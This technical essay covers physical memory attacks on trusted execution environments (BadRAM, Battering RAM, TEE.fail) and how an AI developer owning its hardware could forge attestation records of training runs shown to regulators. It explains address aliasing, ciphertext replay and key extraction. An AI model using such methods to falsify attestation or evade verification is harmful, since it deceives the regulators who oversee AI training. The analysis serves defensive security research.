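# Physical memory attacks on confidential computing when the party being verified owns the hardware

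## Memory encryption, attestation and the physical attacks that vendors exclude

Confidential computing lets software run on a machine without the machine's operator being able to read or alter what it does. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a conventional processor needs its working data unencrypted, so whoever administers the machine can read it. To prevent this, processor vendors added the trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates and encrypts a program or virtual machine so that the host's software cannot read or change it. A TEE also produces a signed statement about the software it is running, whose signature an outsider can check against the chip vendor's certificates.

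Vendors built confidential computing for the cloud, where a customer's data sits on somebody else's server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. An AI developer could also give a regulator signed statements from its own machines as evidence of how it trained a model, but the developer would then own the hardware that produces them. Intel and AMD do not promise that a TEE will withstand hardware tampering, and since 2024 researchers have published four attacks that tamper with the memory (BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail).

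Three TEEs matter on ordinary servers. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. The vendors designed these confidential virtual machines mainly to resist attacks by the hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines, gives them memory and controls when they run.

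### Memory modules and the bus

A server keeps most of its working data outside the processor, in DRAM chips on replaceable boards called memory modules, or DIMMs. The modules plug into the motherboard, and the electrical lines between them and the processor form the memory bus. The processor needs roughly 200 to 500 clock cycles to reach a module, compared with 3 to 5 for its smallest internal cache (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). It therefore keeps recently used data in caches and accesses the modules only when it has to, in 64-byte chunks called cache lines.

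The protected zone ends at the edge of the processor package. Inside, data in registers and caches is unencrypted, and access rules keep other software away from it. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts each cache line as it leaves the package and decrypts each one that enters. The memory modules, memory bus and plug-in devices are outside the protected zone. An interposer, a circuit board that can observe or alter the signals between the processor and a memory module, sits between the two, just outside the package.

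### Attestation reports and launch measurements

A dishonest host could run a remote customer's program without isolation and claim otherwise. To let the customer check, the TEE provides an attestation report, a statement signed by the hardware about what software was loaded and on what platform. Intel calls this report a quote.

The central field of the report is the launch measurement, a cryptographic hash of the initial contents of the TEE. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out how AMD computes it. A small separate processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, loads the virtual machine one memory page at a time and folds each page into a running digest:

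new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

Each step's input includes the previous digest, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. The verifier computes the expected value from its own copy of the software and compares the two.

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the kernel's start-up files and settings, and the initial processor state. It leaves out everything loaded afterwards from a disk or a network. For a training run, that would mean the data, and quite possibly the training code, unless software inside the virtual machine records them. TDX has four extra registers to which running software can append hashes of such material. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) find in *Proof of Cloud* that SEV-SNP has no comparable feature. Both designs also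 reserve 64 bytes of the report for data that the protected software chooses. The software can include a random number from the verifier to show that the report is fresh, or the hash of a public key it has just generated, so that the verifier knows that this software is at the other end of an encrypted connection. The field can also hold a hash of a longer document.

The report identifies software but does not show whether it is safe. A virtual machine with a backdoor still gets a valid report, which contains the measurement of the backdoored software. Every field, from the measurement to the 64 free bytes, can be trusted only if the attestation key stays secret. This is the private key that signs attestation reports, and the chip vendor vouches for it.

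### Deterministic memory encryption

Intel's and AMD's current server TEEs encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS (some older AMD parts use a close relative, XEX). Intel, announcing the feature for its Ice Lake processors, described XTS as a standard for encrypting storage. The mode works on blocks of 16 bytes, so one 64-byte line holds four. To encrypt a block P, the engine computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

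where E is AES under a secret key, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and T is the "tweak", a value that the engine obtains by encrypting the block's physical address under a second key. Two equal blocks at different addresses have different tweaks and so different ciphertexts. If an attacker copies ciphertext from one address to another, the engine decrypts it with the wrong tweak and gets garbage.

The formula has no counter or random input, so as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This is deterministic encryption. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, calls the method a codebook and says that an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. For example, if a program only ever writes one of sixteen values to a block, only sixteen ciphertexts can appear there,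 and someone who has learned which ciphertext matches which value can read the program's data off the bus without the key. Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into such blocks, but adds that doing so once only makes the dictionary bigger. The random part has to change on every write, which takes extra storage.

The encryption protects better against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once than against one who can watch it change. In a cold boot attack, a thief removes a DRAM module and reads it in another machine, which is possible because DRAM keeps its contents for a while after the power goes off, and for longer if chilled. The thief gets one ciphertext per address and no earlier one to compare it with, so the encryption holds up well. An interposer on a running machine can record successive ciphertexts for the same addresses for hours. Intel engineers made the same distinction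 when they brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) notes under its comparison of protections that the scheme mitigates only hardware attacks in which the adversary sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. Intel's earlier Ice Lake announcement had made a broader claim, that the encryption offered greater protection against both a frozen, stolen module and "purpose-built attack hardware".

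Besides secrecy, memory needs integrity, meaning its contents have not been altered, and freshness, meaning they are the latest version written. XTS provides neither. The processor decrypts altered ciphertext without raising an error. In a replay attack, the attacker puts old ciphertext back at its original address, and the processor decrypts it and accepts the old data as current. The first SGX processors, made for client machines, detected both attacks with a tree of counters and checks, which Intel dropped on servers to improve speed and save memory.

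Server TEEs rely on access rules instead of the tree. AMD's processors keep a table of who owns each 4 KB page and refuse writes by anyone else. Intel's processors mark each cache line that a TEE has written and return a fixed pattern to other software that tries to read it. Newer AMD processors can also hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. These rules are effective against software because all of its requests pass through the processor. An interposer sits on the wires between the processor and memory, so it can watch or change the traffic after the processor has finished checking. Memory aliasing, which makes two different physical addresses refer to the same memory cells, also bypasses the rules because they apply to addresses, not to the cells themselves.

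Intel offers a stronger mode for TDX, which stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory. The code sits in the memory module beside the data, as Wilke points out, so an attacker who restores an old line can restore its old code too. In Intel's own ratings for physical attacks in the 2026 paper, adding the code raises integrity from "no" to "partial" but leaves confidentiality at "partial" and replay protection at "no".

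### The Intel and AMD signing chains

An attacker who can read selected data on the memory bus will look first for the keys that sign attestation reports. Whether those keys ever cross the bus depends on the vendor.

Intel's chain starts with a secret that Intel burns into each processor and keeps a copy of. Intel derives a per-processor key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from this secret and issues a certificate for the public half. A machine with several processors generates a shared secret when its owner first sets it up and registers that secret with Intel, which then issues the certificate. Two small SGX programs from Intel run on the machine. One, the quoting enclave, generates the attestation key. The other, the provisioning certification enclave, can derive the PCK. It checks that the quoting enclave is genuine and signs the attestation key's public half with the PCK.

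TDX reuses this machinery from SGX. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, the TDX module first produces a report with a code that only the same machine can check. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with the attestation key to produce the quote. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the verifier starts from Intel's certificate for the PCK, uses it to check the attestation key, and then uses that key to check the signature on the quote.

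Despite their special authority, the two enclaves run on the main processor cores without special hardware, and their memory, like that of any SGX program, is held in DRAM under deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) therefore counts SGX and TDX among the TEEs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where a physical attacker can extract it. The PCK is more valuable to an attacker than the attestation key. In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call the provisioning certification enclave the single source of trust for both technologies. Anyone who has a PCK can certify an attestation key that no Intel enclave generated, and then use that key to sign any report.

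AMD's chain is shorter. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for each chip's own key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip derives the VCEK from its fused secrets and its firmware versions, so a firmware update changes the key. The Secure Processor signs attestation reports directly with the VCEK. Cloud providers enrolled with AMD can use a substitute key that does not reveal which chip signed the report.

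| Key | What it signs | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root | Certificates for PCKs | At Intel |
| Intel PCK | The machine's attestation key | Provisioning certification enclave, in main memory |
| Intel attestation key | Quotes | Quoting enclave, in main memory |
| AMD root and family keys | Certificates for chips | At AMD |
| AMD VCEK | Attestation reports | Secure Processor, on the die |

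On this point AMD's design is less exposed to a bus tap, but it has failed in other ways. Asad and colleagues recount how researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the VCEK's seed from an earlier generation of chips using software alone. AMD machines also keep in main memory the virtual machine's own secrets and, for each virtual machine, a page encrypted by the Secure Processor that holds the launch measurement before it goes into a report. If the virtual machine's software generates a signing key, has the hash of the public half put in the attestation report and then signs a training log with the key, the log depends on a key in DRAM on both AMD and Intel hardware.

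### What the vendors exclude, and why

All of this is consistent with what the vendors promised. AMD's white paper introducing SEV-SNP (2020) lists the threats the design does and does not address. SEV-SNP can block offline analysis of DRAM chips, as in a cold boot attack. Attacks on the memory bus while the virtual machine is running are out of scope because, AMD says, they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources to perform". Intel's reasoning was different. Johnson and colleagues argued that the full protection of client SGX used too much memory and bandwidth at server scale, and that the remaining protection would still keep out software attackers.

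Both companies held to these positions in 2025. On 30 September, AMD said in bulletin AMD-SB-3024, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), that it planned no mitigation for Battering RAM because the exploit fell outside its published threat model. It said the same about TEE.fail on 28 October in bulletin AMD-SB-3040, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel listed the affected processors, from the 4th-generation Xeon to the Xeon 6, in a notice the same day, *TEE.fail* (2025), and left its earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged.

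AMD's bulletins on Battering RAM and TEE.fail both cite the threat table in its 2020 white paper, which has two rows for physical attacks, "Offline DRAM analysis" and "Active DRAM corruption". Battering RAM fits the second row because it manipulates a live bus, but TEE.fail only reads traffic on the bus of a running machine, which neither row covers. AMD's exclusions can also change. After BadRAM, AMD added a start-up check for aliased memory, and current attestation reports show whether the machine completed it.

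The argument that physical attacks are too difficult has become much weaker. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment to tap a memory bus, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The remaining justification is the assumption that server TEEs will run in data centres with guards and locked cages, whose operator has no wish to attack its own machines. Asad and colleagues note that the company that houses a cloud server usually also runs the hypervisor, so the SEV-SNP threat model classes the same company as trusted in its role as physical host and as an adversary in its role as hypervisor operator. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users have to trust the physical host of their confidential virtual machines.

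### Three arrangements of prover, owner and verifier

How risky that trust is depends on who the host is. In attestation, a prover makes a claim about its computation and an outside verifier checks it. The hardware may belong to a third party or to the prover.

| Arrangement | Prover | Holder of the machine | Verifier | What the holder could gain by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant on a reputable cloud | The tenant | The cloud company | The tenant itself, or its customers | Little, at great risk to its business |
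| Owner serving strangers | The owner | The owner | Remote users | The users' secrets, or their money |
| Developer attesting its own training | The developer | The developer | A regulator or another government | A false record of the training run |

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is fairly harmless for a tenant on a reputable cloud. The cloud company hosts the computation and makes no claim about it. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because they assume the provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This argument about incentives applies better to the company than to a bribed technician. Still, the person with access to the memory slots is normally not the one who wants a false report.

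That separation disappears when a machine's owner serves strangers. Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a machine, located anywhere, if it presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues note that many such projects adopted TEEs so that users would not have to trust the operator. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes an adversary who has full physical control of the host machine and its firmware settings but cannot forge attestation signatures. These assumptions conflict on TDX, where the second is no longer justified because Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date.

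A developer that attests its own training has the same physical access and more reason to use it. It owns the building and has the resources, so neither of the obstacles AMD names, local access and resources, would stop it. Even the old figure of $170,000 is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model, so the fall in price changes little here, though it matters a great deal for blockchain networks. The developer can also work on a machine for as long as it likes with nobody watching, and it controls the host software and firmware settings.

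A developer that owns the hardware also wants something different from the memory. In a cloud, the host might try to steal the tenant's data. A developer already knows its own training data and model weights, so the hardware only has to prevent it from signing or altering a report. The verifier cares only whether the record is true, and on Intel's platforms that depends on whether the machine's owner can read a particular key from its memory modules.

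Related systems handle this problem differently. *Kettle* (2026), a system in which a TEE attests how a piece of software was built, follows the chip vendors in placing invasive physical attacks by the hardware operator out of scope. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which uses TEEs to certify properties of proprietary software without disclosing it, notes that a developer hosting the TEE itself could forge the certificates. It argues that the machine should belong to a neutral party with no incentive to cheat either side, and that a cloud provider is the natural candidate if it meets that condition. An AI developer that trained on rented machines would similarly be closer to the position of an ordinary cloud tenant, provided the machines' owner had no stake in what the record shows.

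## BadRAM: a memory module that misreports its size

The rules that keep a host out of a TEE's memory apply to addresses, so they work only if each address maps to its own memory cells. In December 2024, researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham showed that anyone who could handle an AMD server's memory modules could break this assumption with about $10 of equipment. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used the method in *BadRAM* to make an altered confidential virtual machine pass attestation as the original. Wilke's doctoral thesis gives the fullest account.

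### The configuration chip

Memory modules vary in size and speed, so a server has to identify them at start-up. Each module carries a small rewritable chip, the Serial Presence Detect (SPD) chip, which describes the module in a standard format. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, reads every module's SPD chip. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the SPD chip stores the clock frequency, latency, organisation and capacity of the module's DRAM chips. The BIOS uses these values to configure the memory controller, the part of the processor that translates each physical address into a module, row and column.

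The SPD chip has no signature or other authentication, so the BIOS cannot detect whether someone has changed the factory's values. Counterfeiters had already used this to pass off cheap modules as better ones. JEDEC, which sets the standard, requires manufacturers to lock the basic configuration against overwriting, but it also requires that someone with physical access to the module can undo the lock. The older DDR3 standard allowed a permanent lock, but the researchers bypassed one by removing the chip and emulating it with their own hardware.

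### One address bit too many

A module with eight memory cells needs three address bits, which give addresses from 000 to 111. If somebody edits the SPD chip to describe sixteen cells, the memory controller starts using four bits, and the machine appears to have addresses from 0000 to 1111. The module has no circuitry for the extra bit on the left and ignores it.

| Address used by the processor | Bits the module acts on | Cell reached |
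|---|---|---|
| 0101 (5) | 101 | 5 |
| 1101 (13) | 101 | 5 |
| 0110 (6) | 110 | 6 |
| 1110 (14) | 110 | 6 |

Addresses 5 and 13 are now aliases. The processor still treats them as two separate places, each with its own permissions. If address 5 belongs to a confidential virtual machine and address 13 to the host, the processor blocks a host write to 5 but allows one to 13, which changes the contents of cell 5.

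Memory encryption does not prevent this. On AMD systems, software can choose whether an access goes through the encryption engine, so the host can read address 13 without decryption and get the ciphertext that the virtual machine left in the cell. The host can also overwrite that ciphertext, or save it and replay it later. The virtual machine still reads through address 5, so the tweak matches and the old data decrypts correctly.

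The same change on a real module doubles its apparent size. On two Intel machines, the surplus bit corresponded to a single bit of the physical address, much as in the example. On the AMD machine, the memory was split into several chunks, each with a different aliasing rule, so the researchers had to search for matching addresses, though only once for each memory configuration. The largest modules have no spare address bit to exploit. Wilke notes that this is not much of an obstacle, because servers have many slots and one tampered module is enough.

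### The reverse map table

On SEV-SNP, the processor checks the reverse map table to decide who may access a page of memory. AMD introduced the table because, in earlier versions of SEV, a malicious hypervisor could swap two of a virtual machine's pages without the virtual machine detecting it. The hypervisor could do this because it keeps the tables that translate the addresses a virtual machine treats as physical into real physical addresses. The SEVered attacks used such swaps to make a service inside the virtual machine decrypt the virtual machine's memory for the attacker.

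The reverse map table has an entry for each page of physical memory that a protected virtual machine might use. The entry records whether the page belongs to a virtual machine, the hypervisor or the firmware. If it belongs to a virtual machine, the entry also records which one and the address at which that machine expects to find the page. When the host tries to write to a page, the processor blocks the write unless the entry shows that the page belongs to the hypervisor. When a virtual machine uses a page, the processor checks that the hypervisor's translation agrees with the entry. The hypervisor can reassign a page through special instructions, but this clears a "validated" mark in the entry, and the virtual machine must approve the change before it can use the page.

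These checks don't detect an alias because the processor looks up the address in the request. In the toy example, the entry for address 5 names the virtual machine and the entry for address 13 names the hypervisor. The processor therefore allows a host write to 13, and neither entry records that the two addresses share a cell.

The table is also exposed. It is stored in ordinary DRAM, in a range that the processor does not let the hypervisor write to, and the researchers found that its contents are not encrypted. With an alias of that range, a hypervisor can edit the entries directly. The researchers swapped two protected pages of a virtual machine by changing the hypervisor's translation and the table entries together, so that they still agreed. The researchers say this makes the SEVered attacks possible again and in effect downgrades SEV-SNP to SEV-ES, the version before it.

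### An altered virtual machine with the expected measurement

Replay did more damage than page swapping because it compromised the launch measurement. While a virtual machine is loading, the AMD Secure Processor keeps the measurement's running digest in an encrypted page of DRAM called the guest context. Every virtual machine gets a fresh encryption key, so ciphertext from one launch of an image is useless in the next. But the Secure Processor encrypts all guest contexts with a single key of its own, which changes only when the machine restarts. Old ciphertext from a guest context therefore remains valid for a later virtual machine whose context occupies the same physical page.

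The researchers launched an unmodified image and saved the ciphertext of its measurement. They then launched a version with a backdoor, which the Secure Processor measured correctly. Before the Secure Processor completed the launch, the researchers used an alias to replace the result with the saved ciphertext. The Secure Processor's record then held the measurement of the unmodified image.

The attack defeats both of SEV-SNP's ways to check a launch measurement. A customer can supply the expected value in advance, and the Secure Processor compares it with the stored one before it lets the virtual machine start. Software inside the virtual machine can also request an attestation report later, and the Secure Processor copies the stored value into the report. The attack changes what the attestation key signs but not the key itself, so the signature is genuine, and a remote verifier who checks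 the signature, the certificates and the measurement will find nothing wrong.

The team demonstrated the attack on a common setup in which a small measured system starts first, passes attestation and then receives the key to an encrypted disk. The backdoored version of this system still passed attestation and leaked the key to the hypervisor, which could then read and change everything on the disk. The customer could not have found the backdoor afterwards, because the small system is no longer accessible once the main system is running.

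The earlier step, in which the report identifies one image while another runs, is the useful one for a developer attesting its own training run. On a vulnerable machine, the developer could make the report show the measurement of any image it had launched since the last restart.

The team ran the full attack on one AMD server, with a third-generation EPYC processor and a single tampered DDR4 module. AMD's list of affected products also includes fourth-generation EPYC processors.

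### When the attacker needs physical access

An attacker needs to handle the module only once, and can then do the rest remotely with administrator rights on the host. Wilke gives a malicious employee and a supply-chain attack as examples of how a tampered module could get into a data centre. The module contains no additional hardware, so an inspector who opened the server would see nothing unusual.

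In some cases the attacker needs no physical access. An administrator can change the SPD chip from software on the running machine if the manufacturer left the chip unlocked and the motherboard does not block such writes. The researchers examined 24 modules and found two with the basic configuration unprotected, both desktop modules. All 14 registered modules, the type their test servers took, were locked. A malicious BIOS could also configure the memory controller with a false size, regardless of what is stored on the chip, although replacing a server's BIOS is harder than editing an SPD chip.

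The software route has since become practical on personal computers. Collins, Chothia and colleagues used it in *Download More RAM* (2026) to defeat the strongest memory protections in Windows. Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sell at least one product line with an unprotected chip, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026). Microsoft's April 2026 updates protect machines that have Secure Boot enabled against the attack in its current form. This work concerned consumer memory and did not target SEV-SNP.

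### Results on Intel and Arm designs

The researchers tried the same kind of tampered module on three Intel machines, one for each of Intel's designs. For Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which also protects whole virtual machines, they had only design documents because no hardware was on sale. The table shows the situation before AMD's fix, and "read" in it means reading ciphertext.

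| TEE | Read | Write | Replay | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes | None at the time |
| Classic Intel SGX | Yes | No | No | Cryptographic integrity and freshness |
| Scalable Intel SGX | No | No | No | Ownership bit and alias check |
| Intel TDX | No | No | No | Ownership bit and alias check |
| Arm CCA | Untested | Untested | Untested | Design suggests it needs an alias check |

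Classic SGX, the original version for small amounts of memory, does not check for aliases, and the test machine started normally with a tampered module. SGX's tree of counters would have detected altered or replayed data and locked the processor, but an attacker could still use the aliases to see where a program wrote. The ciphertext changes on every write, even when the data stays the same, so comparing it before and after shows which 64-byte line the program wrote to. The researchers confirmed this with an enclave that wrote to random places in a 4,096-byte buffer. An operating system that can only watch page faults would learn that the program had touched the buffer, but not where.

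Intel had foreseen aliasing when it dropped the tree from its server processors. Johnson and colleagues distinguished two cases, in which the second address lies either inside or outside the region reserved for SGX. If it lies outside, ordinary software could use it to reach protected memory. To prevent this, the processor sets the ownership bit on each line a TEE has written, which hides the line from ordinary software. It stores the bit in the memory's spare error-correction space. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote last, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

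If both addresses lie inside the reserved region, a malicious enclave could use one of them to reach another enclave's memory. The ownership bit does not prevent this, because enclaves wrote both lines and both are marked. Johnson and colleagues wrote that no hardware could be added to detect such aliases at run time. Instead, trusted firmware checks for them at boot, before SGX becomes available.

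The tests supported this. On the scalable SGX server, when the reserved region was small enough to contain no internal aliases, enclaves ran and reads through an alias returned zeros. When the researchers enlarged the region until it contained such aliases, the server stopped with an error before loading the operating system. TDX has no reserved region, so Intel has to check all of memory. The TDX server started with a tampered module installed, but neither TDX nor SGX would run on it. Intel has not published its method, but the researchers inferred from these results that the check covers all of memory.

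### Firmware checks at boot

AMD fixed BadRAM although the company excludes physical attacks from its threat model. It told the researchers it did so because the attack was cheap and the mitigation relatively easy. The researchers had reported BadRAM in February 2024, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 10 December, when it published bulletin AMD-SB-3015, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

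With the fix, AMD's own start-up firmware no longer relies on the SPD chip alone. It measures how the memory responds to each address bit and compares the result with the size the chip reports. Wilke describes one way to do this without scanning the whole memory. In the toy example, the firmware would write a random value to address 0000 and then read address 1000. If the same value came back, the fourth bit would have no effect. Four such tests cover all sixteen addresses. A 32 GB module has about 540 million cache lines, but 29 bits can distinguish them, so in principle about thirty tests would be enough. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) uses aliases to attack Arm's older TrustZone protection, then presents an alias check for Arm processors that added about one second to the boot time.

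SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed AMD's updates stop the attack. David Oswald, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* that most cloud providers would have installed the updates. That reassures cloud customers, but a developer attesting its own training chooses which firmware to install. AMD also recommends modules with locked SPD chips and good physical security, but both depend on the owner's cooperation.

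For an outside verifier, a more useful part of the fix is a new flag in the attestation report, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which shows that the check has run since the last reset and found no aliases. The Secure Processor signs the flag with the rest of the report, so a verifier can refuse any report without it, whatever the owner says about the firmware. Intel's design gives much the same assurance without a flag, because TDX and SGX do not start if the check fails. On AMD machines, reports from before the October 2024 firmware cannot show that the check ran, and updating a server later does not change this for training records it has already signed.

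The flag is also only as reliable as the VCEK that signs it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts that key's seed on third-generation EPYC processors. Anyone with the seed could sign a report with the flag set for a machine that had never run the check. *Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack on the reverse map table that needs no alias, so an alias check does not test for it. The attack misroutes the Secure Processor's writes while SEV-SNP is starting up, which makes the table wrong from the beginning and also allows forged attestation.

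Even with a sound key and a correct table, the alias check tests the memory only as it was at boot. That is enough against a false SPD entry, because the module's wiring doesn't change afterwards. It would not be enough if software could change how the memory controller translates addresses while the machine was running. The security researcher Christopher Domas did this on AMD processors older than the EPYC line and reached memory that the processor's access rules should have protected, according to InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026). Firmware therefore has to lock the address translation settings during boot for the result of an alias check to remain valid.

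Locked settings do not help if the hardware outside the processor changes its behaviour. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised this possibility in their May 2025 conference talk, and Wilke's thesis notes that an interposer or a modified module could easily evade a boot-time check by passing every address through correctly during the test and aliasing only later. Intel's ownership bit would still catch some of these aliases, because the processor checks it on every read, but not those between two protected addresses. The same group later built such an interposer, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros, and KU Leuven described it as evidence that the underlying hardware was still exposed after the BadRAM fixes.

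## Battering RAM: address aliasing switched on after boot

The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer to redirect memory addresses while the machine is running. Four researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, all of whom had worked on BadRAM, published it on 30 September 2025, and Asad and colleagues list the paper under the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The Battering RAM team read and changed the unencrypted contents of enclaves on Intel's scalable SGX, the server version without the tree of counters. On AMD's SEV-SNP with the BadRAM fixes in place, they made an attestation report show the measurement of one virtual machine while a different one was running.

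### An alias that does not exist at boot

A BadRAM module has the wrong size written in its configuration chip, so its aliases already exist when the machine starts, and a boot-time check can find them. Battering RAM uses a genuine module with a genuine configuration chip. The interposer changes the address signals on their way to the module, but only when the attacker switches it on.

Suppose a module really has sixteen cells and uses all four address bits. During boot, the interposer passes every address through unchanged. Later it forces the leftmost bit to zero:

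| Address from the processor | Cell reached during boot | Cell reached after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 (5) | 5 | 5 |
| 1101 (13) | 13 | 5 |

Addresses 5 and 13 are now aliases, and an attacker can use them in the same way as with BadRAM.

AMD's alias check runs at boot, while every address bit still affects which memory location is accessed, so the machine passes. De Meulemeester and colleagues had already labelled the boot-time checks "TOCTOU?" in the slides for their BadRAM talk. The term is short for "time of check to time of use" and refers to flaws in which something changes after a system checks it but before the system relies on it.

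Repeating the check while the machine runs would make the attack harder but would not prevent it, because an alias only has to exist long enough to copy or replace some ciphertext. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can patch the vulnerability.

This also limits what a verifier can learn from ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, the flag AMD added to attestation reports after BadRAM. The flag is accurate on a machine with a Battering RAM interposer, but no field in the report records whether aliases appeared after the check.

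### What an attacker can do with captured ciphertext

An alias gives the attacker access to a memory cell, but the cell holds ciphertext. Whether the attacker can use it depends on the key and the tweak, an address-dependent value that the encryption engine mixes into each block. The ciphertext decrypts correctly if both are the same when it is read back as when it was first written. The table follows from how the two designs assign keys. In it, "owner" means the enclave or virtual machine using the address.

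| Where the attacker puts the ciphertext | Scalable SGX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner, same address | Old data, accepted as current | Old data, accepted as current |
| Different owner, same address | Readable plaintext | Garbage |
| Different address | Garbage | Garbage |

The first row is ordinary replay, and both designs are vulnerable to it because neither checks freshness. As the second row shows, the Intel attack went further than the AMD one because Scalable SGX encrypts the memory of all enclaves with a single key, whereas SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own.

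### Reading and writing enclaves on scalable SGX

The encryption does not distinguish between two enclaves on the same Intel server, so they depend on the processor's access rules to keep them apart. An attacker who controls the host can load their own enclave and use it to decrypt another enclave's data.

The ownership bit prevents ordinary software from doing this through an alias, but it does not distinguish one enclave from another. Johnson and colleagues relied on the boot-time check to rule out aliases between two protected addresses. An interposer that creates such aliases after boot therefore defeats the design's only protection against them.

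Because the tweak depends on the physical address, the attacker has to capture the ciphertext while the victim is using an address and replay it when the attacker's enclave is using the same address. The host's operating system decides which physical pages each enclave gets, so an attacker who controls the host can arrange this. The encryption engine then decrypts the ciphertext with the same key and tweak that encrypted it, and the attacker's enclave can read the victim's plaintext.

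To write to the victim's memory, the attacker reverses this process. The attacker's enclave writes chosen data at the address, and the engine encrypts it. The attacker captures the ciphertext and puts it back at that address when the victim is using it. The victim then decrypts the attacker's data as its own, although the attacker never learns the encryption key.

Both abilities threaten attestation. Intel's two signing enclaves have the same memory encryption as any other enclave, so an attacker who can read arbitrary enclave memory can in principle read the attestation key and the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). TEE.fail, published four weeks after Battering RAM, extracted a PCK by monitoring the memory bus.

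Write access to an enclave's memory gives an owner a way to deceive a verifier without any key. The processor measures the enclave only while loading it, so the owner could change the program afterward and later reports would still contain the original measurement. AMD's alias check has a similar gap, except that here the program itself changes after the check.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded by pointing to Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key (TME-MK), a feature on some Xeon processors that Intel said could give additional protection. Intel's specification (2026) describes the basic version as memory encryption with a single key, while the multi-key version can use different keys for different pages. Separate keys would prevent one enclave from decrypting another's data (the second row of the table), but not the replay in the first row, where the owner, the key and the address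 all stay the same. SEV-SNP already uses separate keys, and the researchers still broke its attestation.

### An old launch measurement on a patched AMD server

Battering RAM reuses the replay attack from BadRAM against AMD SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP's separate keys for virtual machines do not protect the launch measurements, because these are stored in guest contexts, which the AMD Secure Processor encrypts with a single key of its own. In the table's terms, all guest contexts have the same owner, so an old measurement put back at the same address decrypts correctly.

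Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), an electronic test equipment maker's review of interposer attacks, describes this replay of the launch measurement as the core of the AMD attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the replay could let an attacker place arbitrary backdoors in a virtual machine without arousing suspicion.

Unlike BadRAM, Battering RAM works on a server with AMD's updates installed. It would deceive even a verifier that accepted only reports with current firmware and a completed alias check, because both of those fields would be correct. The false field would be the measurement, which the verifier cannot check independently because it relies on the report to learn it.

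Replay also remains possible after the launch. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so an attacker can restore a single old value without changing the data around it. For example, if a program stores the result of a check in memory and reads it later, the attacker could restore the result of an earlier check. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt either value, but must know where the program stores the result and when it changes. This is easier for an attacker who wrote the program, such as a developer attesting its own training run.

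### Tampering compared with listening

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published another interposer attack, WireTap, at about the same time. According to Keysight, WireTap's interposer only records memory traffic, while Battering RAM's changes it.

With a passive interposer, the processor reads back exactly what it last wrote, so the program runs normally and the attacker gains only information. For a developer that attests its own training, the only information worth stealing is a signing key. If no useful key crosses the memory bus, a passive attack does little to help the developer falsify the record.

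An active interposer can change what the processor computes by changing what it reads. The AMD attack produces a false report even though the signing key stays secret and the Secure Processor works as designed. Keeping the signing key off the memory bus, as AMD's design does, protects against a passive interposer but does not stop this attack. The contents of the report also have to be protected from replay until the Secure Processor signs them.

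The two kinds of attack also leave a vendor with different remedies. If somebody discovers that an attestation key has leaked, the vendor can revoke its certificate, and verifiers can reject everything the key has signed. After a replay on SEV-SNP, there is no leaked key to revoke. The same VCEK may have signed both true and false reports, and a verifier can't tell which are false from the reports alone.

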